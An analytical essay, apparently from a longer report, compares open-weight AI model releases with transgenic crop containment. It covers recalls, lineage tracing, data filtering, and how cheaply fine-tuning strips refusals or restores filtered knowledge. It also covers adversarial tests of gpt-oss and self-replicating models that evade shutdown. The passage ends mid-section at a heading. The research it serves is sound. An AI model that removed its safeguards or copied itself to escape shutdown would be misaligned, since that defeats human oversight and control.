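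These copies were downloaded more than almost any new model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked the models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4%, and an archive of it came fifth with 1.1%. The original dates from 2022, so these entries must be the re-uploads, which the ranking treated as new models. Together they had more downloads than the top model, DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China that had 2.8%. Software that fetches the model automatically probably accounted for some of the downloads.

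Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that generates recordings of up to four speakers, on 25 August 2025 and then found people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company had removed the speech-generating code by 5 September, though the page still links to the weights of a smaller version. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page of an unofficial package, dates the deletion of the largest version to 4 September and links to backups of the code and weights from the same day. Programmers install Python software from PyPI, so anyone could get the deleted code with one command. Two days later the package's maintainer announced that unofficial fine-tuning code was coming. Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, a later mirror, argues that Microsoft's original MIT licence still covers the weights, which would let people legally keep sharing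 them.

Advance notice makes copying even easier. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Its users organized to archive the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes where the models went.

All these withdrawals failed because a single surviving copy is enough to restore the rest. Suppose $n$ people have downloaded a model and each independently deletes it with probability $d$. The chance that every copy disappears is

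$$d^n.$$

If each person has a 99% chance of complying ($d$ = 0.99), the chance that everyone deletes their copy is 37% for 100 downloaders and about 0.004% for 1,000. News outlets mostly cover withdrawals of popular models, so these cases are a poor guide to obscure ones. A developer who deletes a model that only a handful of people downloaded may well get rid of it permanently.

### Use

Most models go out of fashion quickly. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) measured turnover among the site's 1,000 most downloaded models at four dates from June 2022 to April 2024. About half the models changed from one list to the next, and 2,535 appeared at least once, compared with only 1,127 packages on NPM, a site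 for sharing JavaScript code. But some models dropped off the Hugging Face list and later returned.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) instead counted scientific papers that used a model as part of their method. She collected 108,514 papers citing any of 62 language models, and a classifier identified 22,504 that had used the model. For 57 of the models, use rose, peaked and fell. Lifespans, defined as the time a model's use stays above half its peak, shrank by 23% with each later year of release. At that rate, a model lasts less than half as long as one released three years earlier ($0.77^3 \approx 0.46$). Whether the weights were open made little difference.

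A model can reach the end of its lifespan, in this sense, and still have many users. If 1,000 papers a year relied on it at its peak and 400 do now, its lifespan is over. As Trišović points out, scientists may stop citing a model once it becomes a standard tool, which makes its use appear to fall faster than it does.

People gradually stop building on old models too. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula for the citations of scientific papers and fitted it to the number of fine-tuned models $c(t)$ that people had made from a base model $t$ months after its release:

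$$c(t) = e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1.$$

Here $\Phi$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set how soon and how gradually it rises, and $\lambda$ measures the model's appeal. The number of fine-tuned versions approaches $e^{\lambda}-1$ over time, so a base model with $\lambda$ = 5 would end up with about 147.

The curve fitted most base models reasonably well, but it couldn't reproduce the sudden jumps in a few of them. The formula also always levels off, so a good fit to a young model doesn't show that interest in it will fade. Its forecasts can be badly wrong. From 20 days of download data, Bhandari and colleagues expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Longpre and colleagues, who count at most one download per user per day, found only 2.2 billion for all models over five years.

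Old models still dominated the download rankings in August 2026. Longpre and colleagues attribute this mainly to automated downloads. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M when its developers test new code. Longpre's group therefore measures popularity by counting only downloads from a model's first year. This excludes most automated traffic, but it also excludes everyone who still relies on an older model. The real use of old models is probably somewhere between what the total and first-year counts suggest.

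### Old weights with new tools

Ordinary users abandon a model when a better one appears, but someone with a harmful purpose will switch only if the new model is better for that purpose, and stronger safeguards may make it worse. People who wanted explicit images still chose Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Comfy-Org describes as several major generations behind, partly because it was lightly filtered.

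A model also keeps its abilities when better ones appear. A synthetic voice that could fool a bank in 2025 will be just as convincing after newer voice models are released, although the bank may stop trusting voices. But once people can download several other models that imitate voices equally well, recalling the first one achieves little, because its marginal risk (the risk it adds to what other sources already make possible) has fallen close to zero.

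An old model can become more capable in practice without any change to its weights. A language model only produces text, so what it can accomplish depends on its harness, the software that carries out its commands, shows it the results and lets it try again. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025, with a harness built for testing network security, could escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and hack into most networks. Ptacek was giving an opinion, not reporting an experiment, but tests before release do measure only what a model can do with the tools available at the time. Someone with a copy can later add better tools, fine-tune it with better methods or run thousands of copies on cheaper hardware. Defenders can use the same advances to find and fix weaknesses, so the overall danger need not grow.

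### Effects that outlast use

Even if everyone stopped using a model, some of its effects would remain. Turning off a spam bot stops the spam, and a bank can sometimes refund stolen money, but nobody can make people forget a fake image they have already seen. Similarly, the StarLink recall came after people had eaten the maize. Distillation can also transfer a model's skills to a student model, which keeps them after the original is gone.

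A complete recall would also harm scientists who need the model to check a published result that it produced. Trišović notes that they can run archived open weights indefinitely, whereas the provider of a closed model can retire it or change it without telling them. This permanence gives them a reason to choose open weights.

### Finding the descendants

If a base model has a flaw, its derivatives may have it too, and recalling it would mean finding them. Uploaders' own records are not enough to do this. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face and found that about 60% had no description or one without useful information about ancestry. After inspecting 500 descriptions by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models had descriptions that named their immediate parent, so at most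 about one model in five has its parent recorded.

Investigators can find exact copies by their hashes, but any fine-tuning changes the hash. Horwitz and colleagues therefore compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a short way, so relatives stay close together, while models that started from different random weights are far apart. For two models $u$ and $v$ with $L$ layers each, the distance is the average over the layers:

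$$D(u,v) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert u_l - v_l\rVert.$$

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance almost perfectly matched the number of parent-child steps between two models. Adapters allow an even sharper test. An adapter changes a table of weights in only a few independent directions, so investigators can subtract one model's weights from the other's and count the independent directions in the difference.

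Distance alone can't show which of two models is the parent. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of weights is dominated by a few extreme values:

$$K = \frac{E[(w-\bar{w})^4]}{\left(E[(w-\bar{w})^2]\right)^2},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight and $E$ means the average over all the weights. If half the weights are −1 and half are 1, $K$ = 1. If eight weights out of ten are 0 and the other two are −1 and 1, $K$ = 5. The researchers found that $K$ rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning, so when one model is a fine-tuned version of another, the one with the higher $K$ is probably the parent. An algorithm then chooses the tree with the smallest total distance, with a penalty for each link that contradicts the kurtosis.

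On collections of 105 image models, the method identified between 83% and 100% of the parent-child links correctly, depending on how the researchers fine-tuned the models. Accuracy was 79% for a tree with five levels. Quantizing half the models reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Among five published versions of Stable Diffusion, the method got three of the four links right and mistook a sibling for a parent in the fourth.

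A real search would be harder, because Horwitz and colleagues gave the program the number of separate trees and identified which models came from general training rather than fine-tuning. They also assumed that each model had one parent, although in a small additional experiment they correctly identified both parents of every merged model. But a recall may not require the whole tree. If the flaw was in the base model, investigators only have to find the models close to it. The order of descent matters when the flaw arose partway down a branch, because only the models below that point should have inherited it.

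Some derivatives run only on a company's servers, where outsiders can't examine the weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts instead. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and its descendants inherit much of that increase. Suppose someone fine-tunes model A on mathematics, then fine-tunes A on translation to make model B. Compared with the original base model, B has improved at both tasks, but compared with A it has improved only at translation. A child should therefore differ from its parent by one improvement and little else. To score a candidate parent, Ogawa and colleagues calculate the change $\delta$ in the child's fit to each task, and then

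$$s = \delta_{\text{largest}} - \max\left(\delta_{\text{second}},\, |\delta_{\text{lowest}}|\right).$$

The score is high only if the child fits one task much better than the candidate does and fits the others about equally well.

In 25 small trees of language models, this method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples, and 56% when they had only similar ones. Guessing that every model came directly from the base would have been right 32% of the time. For comparison, they measured distances between the models' weights, which recovered every link but didn't show which model was the parent. Weights are therefore better evidence when investigators can get them.

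The probability method also requires investigators to know the base model and every task used for fine-tuning. It excludes merges and assumes that the collection is complete. That assumption would rarely hold in a recall, because investigators would be looking for unreported derivatives.

Comparing models' output probabilities has an advantage over comparing their weights when someone has deliberately disguised a derivative. Swapping units inside the network can make a derivative look unrelated to its parent without changing its outputs. An investigator comparing weights would first have to match up the units again, but the swap wouldn't affect a comparison of probabilities.

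A DNA test for a transgene detects the inserted sequence itself, whatever the plant's ancestry. The methods for models show ancestry, which is only indirect evidence of a flaw. A derivative may have lost the flaw in later fine-tuning, while an unrelated model may have acquired it through distillation. Investigators would still need to test how each suspect model behaves, and for a backdoor they would need to know or discover the trigger. DNA tests can also search a mixed sample of grain for one variety, whereas each model requires its own comparison. No test can detect a transgene in a plant that nobody samples or a flaw in a model kept on a private disk.

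### Dormant files and living plants

Buried seed eventually dies, and natural selection can remove a gene that harms the plants carrying it once crops stop introducing it. A model's weights don't decline in either way. Disks fail and people delete files, but anyone who still has the weights can make a new copy and use the hash to confirm that it is exact.

However, a missed copy of a model causes less trouble than a missed plant. In Oregon, the bentgrass that crews missed produced seed, which gradually undid their work. A forgotten copy of a model does nothing until somebody runs or shares it, so removing the copies that are easiest to find can reduce harm for as long as the rest stay obscure. But once somebody shares one, the model spreads again far faster than any plant could, as happened within days with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

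The StarLink recall was easier because farmers bought new maize seed every year. Software that downloads a model each time it runs depends on its supplier in a similar way. It stops working when the host deletes the file, at least until somebody points it to another copy. A person who keeps the weights on their own computer is more like a farmer who saves seed.

It should be easiest to stop people from using the largest models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 needs roughly 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight. Very few people have that at home, so most of its users probably depend on a company that could withdraw the service. This control would weaken if hardware became cheaper, or if someone had distilled a smaller model from Kimi K3 before the withdrawal.

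## Containment built in before release

A developer who can't recall a model has to build any lasting protection into the weights before publishing them. Plant scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, most urgently for crops engineered to produce drugs or industrial chemicals. In 2002, maize that ProdiGene had engineered to make a pig vaccine sprouted from the previous season's fallen seed and contaminated a soybean harvest. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* (Clark and Maselko, 2020) reports that 12,000 tons of soybeans had to be destroyed and that the mistake cost ProdiGene about $3.5 million plus a fine.

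### Keeping a gene in the crop

The simplest barrier is distance. Growers leave a gap between engineered plants and anything they could fertilize, since pollen thins out as it travels. The gap around the Oregon bentgrass was too small, and distance doesn't contain seed that stays in the soil. Twenty-two engineered wheat plants turned up in a field in Washington state in 2016. They descended from plants in a trial that Monsanto had ended in 2001, and nobody has explained how they got there.

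Other methods act on the pollen itself. Plants with cytoplasmic male sterility produce no working pollen because of a fault in their mitochondria, the energy-releasing parts of the cell, which a plant inherits from its mother. The sterility isn't always reliable. *Evaluating biological containment strategies for pollen-mediated gene flow* (Hüsken, Prescher and Schiemann, 2010) describes a trial of 22 male-sterile maize hybrids, with three types of sterility, in 17 European environments. In each of the two more stable types, five of the eight hybrids stayed completely sterile everywhere. Hybrids of the third type often regained some fertility, depending on temperature and humidity. Male-sterile maize also needs pollen from other plants to produce grain, so growers would have to mix in about 20% ordinary maize.

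Engineers can instead put the transgene in the chloroplasts, the parts of a cell that capture light. Chloroplasts have their own DNA, and in most crops pollen rarely carries it. Reported rates of transmission through pollen vary by species, from about three seedlings in a million in one tobacco experiment to 2% in petunias. Chloroplast DNA also occasionally moves into the cell's nucleus, and pollen then carries it like any other nuclear gene. Wild pollen can still fertilize the crop, producing hybrid seed with the engineered chloroplasts.

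Another method cuts the transgene out of the pollen as it forms, using an enzyme active only there. In one greenhouse test, 2 of 15,000 tobacco seedlings from crosses with ordinary plants still had the gene, and with a later design none of about 25,000 did. Clark and Maselko, however, say that 99% removal is considered good performance, and they think that is too low for containment.

Genetic use restriction, or "terminator" seed, would stop the next generation from growing. The plant contains a gene for a toxin that kills its own cells, but a piece of DNA blocks the gene. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a substance that triggers an enzyme to cut out the blocking DNA. The crop then grows normally, but the toxin kills the seeds it produces. A seed that misses the treatment stays fertile, so if the system fails, the gene can spread.

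Terminator seed has never been sold. It grows into plants whose own seed is sterile, which would have contained the engineered gene, but its developers wanted the sterility to stop farmers from saving patented seed. That gave farmers their strongest reason to reject it, and many people saw it as a way to entrench a multinational seed monopoly. Clark and Maselko say public opposition is part of the reason it never reached the market, and add that the technology is expensive and makes the crop harder to propagate.

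### How rare an escape has to be

None of these methods is perfect, and Hüsken and colleagues recommend combining them where no gene flow can be tolerated. If two methods each fail once in 1,000 times, and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million. But heat can restore or reduce fertility in several of these systems, so an unusually hot summer might weaken two barriers at once.

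In 2004, Haygood, Ives and Andow modelled containment that leaks. In an account from UW–Madison, the university where Ives worked, Haygood says that people should ask how long an escape will take, not whether it will happen. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose crop pollen would fertilize $n$ wild seeds a year without containment, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them still receive the transgene with containment, and each escaped gene has a probability $p$ of founding a lasting lineage. The average wait in years is then

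$$T = \frac{1}{n\,\varepsilon\,p}.$$

With $n$ = 100,000 and $p$ = 0.02, the average wait is six months if the leak is one in 1,000 and 50 years if it is one in 100,000. Haygood's group calculated that large-scale cultivation needs a failure rate below one in 1,000.

Breeders can also reduce $p$ by placing the transgene next to a gene that handicaps a wild plant. In one experiment, researchers linked herbicide resistance to a dwarfing gene in oilseed rape. Short plants do well enough in a field, but weeds shade them, and hybrids with the linked genes reproduced at only 0.9% of the rate of competing weeds. In the earlier model of arrival against selection, that makes $s$ = 0.991. If the crop supplies 1% of the weeds' genes in each generation, the transgene stays at about 1%, and it nearly disappears within one generation after that supply stops. The protection fails if the two genes separate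 during reproduction, so Clark and Maselko suggest putting a handicapping gene on each side of the transgene.

This kind of containment can work even if it is imperfect, because escapes are rare and the gene makes the plants that receive it less able to survive or reproduce. Whether imperfect containment can also work for models depends on how hard it is to undo their protection.

### Leaving knowledge out

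A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing text about it from the pretraining data. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The aim was to keep the models from learning information related to biological weapons, with a harmless but related body of biology used as a stand-in.

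Their software searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. The strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of these terms. A milder version, applied only in the last stage of training, sent flagged documents to a classifier that restored about half of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

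The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder of two knowledge tests. O'Brien's group saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

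In the most informative experiment, O'Brien's group took models that had learned the biology and applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when a chosen topic comes up. They then fine-tuned both these models and the filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained the suppressed knowledge. The articles contained none of it, so it must still have been in the weights. The filtered models did not change, because they had no such knowledge to recover.

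Suppressed knowledge therefore only has to be uncovered, whereas a model has to be taught anything it never learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that leaving knowledge out has an advantage because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. That is true, but someone with suitable data can still add the capability.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien's group doubt that their result is enough, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more for little extra. They think obtaining the data could be a greater obstacle. Building the stand-in collection and its tests cost other researchers more than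 $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien's group wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the relevant summary was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the prompts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. But a user who can find the right paper may not need much help from a model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for answers in their field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, although they knew of no direct test in large ones.

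Filtering training data works better against some harms than others. Removing toxic text has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because being rude or willing to help with a crime requires no precise facts, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents. Cyberattacks are a difficult case because defenders need much of the knowledge that attackers need.

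### Results from 2026

Maiwald's group tested filtering in protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models.

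Filtering was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for between $47 and $79. That was three to six times the cost for a model with 650 million weights, so filtering might protect much larger models better. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate excludes the work of finding the missing sequences, but most of these are public. Filtering offered little protection without the data barrier that O'Brien's group were counting on.

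Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering, with medicine as the topic to keep out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on medical documents in the opposite direction, so that the model became worse at predicting them. In simplified form, that step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ and $\eta$ are again the weights and the step size, $\ell_{\text{medical}}$ is the model's error on medical text and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus.

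The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to lower each model's error on medical papers to that of an unfiltered model. Unlearning here means suppressing the topic after pretraining.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
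| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning added little at any model size, while suppression during pretraining multiplied the requirement by 20 in the largest model. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of that model's training text. The suppressed models also lost some knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

Part of their advantage disappeared on medical questions. By the end of the fine-tuning, the two largest suppressed models answered these questions at least as well as models protected by a more precise filter. Rathi and Radford (2026) proposed this filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It hides individual tokens so that developers don't have to discard whole documents that contain useful text.

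Developers can also confine a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small set of weights during pretraining, then delete those weights before publication. They can keep the complete model for trusted users and release the reduced one. This resembles cutting a transgene out of an engineered plant's pollen while leaving it in the rest of the plant.

### Safeguards meant to resist alteration

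Most developers would rather protect a finished model than repeat its pretraining. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, including simulating attempts to alter the model during training so that its safeguards survive them. According to Casper's group, inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests.

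These numbers probably overstate the gap, because each step usually covers a batch of examples. With 16 examples per step, as in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. But outside testers have repeatedly defeated methods designed for this purpose. One reason is that each method trains against a narrow range of alterations, and a safeguard that survives one kind can fail against another. Results also depend on the settings the tester chooses. To make comparisons fairer, *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

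The safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. This affects every honest user, and someone who removes the safeguard may even end up with a better model. The dwarfing gene in oilseed rape, by contrast, handicaps mainly the weeds that acquire it.

### One alteration is enough

The calculation for leaky containment gives a much shorter time to failure for models than for crops. Let $n$ now be the number of people who download a protected model each year, $\varepsilon$ the fraction who undo the protection and post the result, and $p$ the probability that a posted copy stays available. With 100,000 downloads a year and an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000, ten altered versions appear each year. If nearly all stay available, the average wait for the first is about five weeks. For a crop with the same $n$ and $\varepsilon$ but $p$ = 0.02, the average wait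 would be five years.

The two cases differ even more after the first escape. A newly escaped transgene exists in one plant, which may die without offspring, whereas an altered model is complete from the start and ready for anyone to copy. If restoring the missing knowledge costs $80 and 1,000 people use the result, that is eight cents per person. The protection therefore lasts only until the most capable or best-funded person who wants to remove it does so and shares the result, so it hardly matters how difficult the average user would find removing it.

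Gene drives are a closer biological comparison than ordinary transgenes. A gene drive passes itself to more than the usual half of the offspring. Marshall (2009), in *The effect of gene drive on containment of transgenic mosquitoes*, notes that most genes introduced in small numbers disappear, but that a drive makes a gene more invasive. A cage that lets out a few mosquitoes might therefore be adequate for an ordinary transgene but fail to contain a drive.

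OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, in July 2025 for more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reports that hundreds of versions without its refusals have appeared since its release. Removing refusals exposes knowledge the model already has, which is easier than restoring knowledge that filtering kept out. But if someone did restore that knowledge, filtering would not stop people from sharing the restored model in the same way.

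The alteration also seems to do the model little harm. When Maiwald's group restored knowledge of viral proteins to a model with 650 million weights, its error on other proteins rose by less than a tenth as much as its error on viral proteins fell. For most uses, that is a much smaller handicap than dwarfing is for a plant competing with tall weeds.

The plant lesson still applies where people have reasons not to share. Someone who restores a model's knowledge of biological weapons for their own use may prefer to keep the model secret, and then the next person has to repeat all the work. That work is hardest where data is scarce, so controlling dangerous datasets could protect models better than any change to their weights. But datasets are easy to copy too. Once somebody publishes one, others can use it on every later model and need only the computing power.

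### Trials before publication

Before planting a new crop widely, developers grow it in small, isolated plots that they can watch and destroy. A model developer can do something similar by offering access through its own servers, first to selected testers and then to the public, before publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., 2025) proposes making each step towards openness depend on evidence of safety.

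During this stage the developer can see what people try to do with the model, and can still change it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. A developer can also let testers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues suggest placing few restrictions on the testers' training data, so that the developer sees realistic misuse before the weights are public. The developer can also invite outside teams to attack the safeguards, which would expose some of the overconfidence in reports by the safeguards' inventors.

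A developer can give testers some of a model's layers and run the rest on its own server, but this slows the model down, and testers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption that lets people use a model without reading its weights works in practice only for models with tens of millions of weights, far smaller than current language models.

A trial before release is useful only while it stays confined, and confinement has failed for both crops and models. Monsanto's engineered wheat reappeared 15 years after its trial ended, and the first LLaMA weights leaked within about a week of Meta offering them to approved researchers. Letting testers use a model through a server is safer than giving them the weights, because they never hold a copy they could pass on.

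Even a well-confined trial can miss problems that depend on place and time. Hüsken's group describe oilseed rape bred to keep its flowers closed to contain its pollen. Between 0.5% and 33% of the flowers opened partly, depending on the variety, site, year and date, so a single trial could have measured a rate anywhere in that range. Similarly, a staged release tests a model only with the tools available at the time. People planning serious harm also have good reason to wait until the weights are released, since nobody can watch what they do with their own copy.

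Small trials are particularly poor at finding rare misuse. If 0.3% of the public would misuse a model, a trial with 1,000 testers who behave exactly like the public would still have a 5% chance of finding no misuse. Among a million people who download the weights, 0.3% would be 3,000 misusers.

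## Whether the spread of copies can lead to worldwide harm

A published model can be stored on millions of disks without hurting anybody, much as the bentgrass gene has persisted for two decades while its damage stayed in three counties. The ruin argument therefore requires more than uncontrolled copying. Damage in one place must also make damage elsewhere more likely, and the harm must keep spreading until the whole system can't recover.

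Most documented harm from open-weight models grows case by case and doesn't spread on its own. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example. People fine-tune an image model on photographs of a real person, usually as an adapter, and share the result. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 downloadable derivatives made to imitate real people, 96% of them aimed at women, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. This harm is worldwide, and a victim may never fully recover from it. But somebody has to choose each victim, and a fake image of one woman doesn't make a fake image of a stranger more likely. Societies can punish the makers, shut the sites and help the victims even while the files survive. Strict rules may still be justified by the number of people hurt and how badly, but not by a risk of ruin.

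The spread of copies could lead to worldwide harm in three ways. A few users could get help from a model with something that spreads by itself, above all a pathogen. Models could copy and run themselves without human help. Or attackers could exploit a flaw that thousands of derivatives share, in many places at once.

### Help with a pathogen

One group with one copy of a model would be enough to start an epidemic, because the disease would spread on its own. Publishing the weights raises this risk because more people can try, and nobody can monitor them or cut off their access.

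Suppose $N$ groups try each year, each would succeed with probability $p$ without the model, and the model multiplies that chance by $u$. As long as the chances stay small, the model adds about

$$N\,p\,(u-1)$$

successful attacks a year. With five groups, a chance of one in 10,000 each and a tenfold increase, that is 0.0045, or one extra attack in about 220 years. If the model raises the chance by only 40%, it is one in 5,000 years. For the harm to become systemic, the pathogen must also pass between people faster than health services can stop it. Ruin requires still more. COVID killed tens of millions of people, which was a systemic harm by any definition, but well over 99% of humanity survived.

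OpenAI tried to measure how much gpt-oss could help an attacker before it published the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked its own model. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained one version on specialist biology questions and web browsing, and another on 264 puzzles from computer security competitions.

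The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek-R1. Hacking ability hardly improved. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. Making that many attempts on a live system would probably lead to detection.

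The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" biological capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level.

This was a much better test than counting how often the published version refuses. It had weaknesses, some of which cut in opposite directions. Wallace's group gave the rival open models no such training, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly simple tools, and they did not put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. (The filtering seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, and gpt-oss still did about as well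 in biology as a similar model trained without that cut.)

The finding that the best open models were no better than o3 also held for only about half a year. On a general index of ability from the research group Epoch AI, o3 scores 147. An open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, reached 148 in January 2026, and its successor reached 152 in April. However, these differences are within the index's margin of error, and general ability is not the same as skill in biology.

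A high score also doesn't show that a person could do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. A random half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time with the safety classifiers off. They worked alone, without lessons, on tasks that resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

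The models did help people make a little more progress. People with AI were more likely to grow cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and tended to get further through each procedure. People with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource. Pooling all the tasks, Hong's group estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, which would matter if enough people were trying.

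Results are very different for work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both findings make sense if beginners are now limited more by hands-on skill than by knowledge. Experts already have that skill, and neither study measured how much AI would help them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can now run some biological design software unaided, which lets more people use it and lets experts try far more designs. Experts seem a greater worry than novices when the risk is a pathogen worse than any in nature.

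### Models that copy and run themselves

A model that could find computers, install itself and keep itself running could multiply without people, as a weed does.

Whether it spread would depend on the same quantity that decides whether an infection does. Let $b$ be the number of new copies that a running copy sets up each day, and $L$ the number of days before somebody shuts it down. Each copy then leaves on average

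$$R = bL$$

successors. If $R$ is below one, an outbreak that starts with one copy dies out after an average of $1/(1-R)$ copies in all, which is five if $R$ = 0.8. If $R$ is above one, the copies can multiply until they run short of hardware or defenders respond.

Publishing a model's weights makes such an outbreak easier to start and harder to end. A closed model would first have to copy its weights out of its developer's systems without permission, while an open model could download them. Even if defenders shut down every running copy, someone with the files could start another the next day, just as crop pollen keeps reintroducing a gene that natural selection removes.

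Hardware limits the spread of copies. A model as large as Kimi K3 would have to rent or break into a data centre for each new copy. Smaller models could run undetected on far more machines, but they are worse at breaking in or earning the rent. But that trade-off is weakening. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

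The tests suggest that models have many of the necessary skills. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Today's models are much stronger. But making a copy in a controlled test shows only that $b$ can be above zero. It shows very little about $L$, because nobody in the test tries to find the copies and shut them down.

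The harm would be unbounded only if $R$ stayed above one after companies and governments noticed the spread, and the copies did something worse than waste electricity. $R$ would fall as the most accessible computers filled up or their owners secured them. A model that improved itself, or broke into systems faster than people could repair them, might keep $R$ above one. Such a model would match the crop argument most closely, because the thing released would also be the thing that spreads.

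### One flaw in thousands of derivatives

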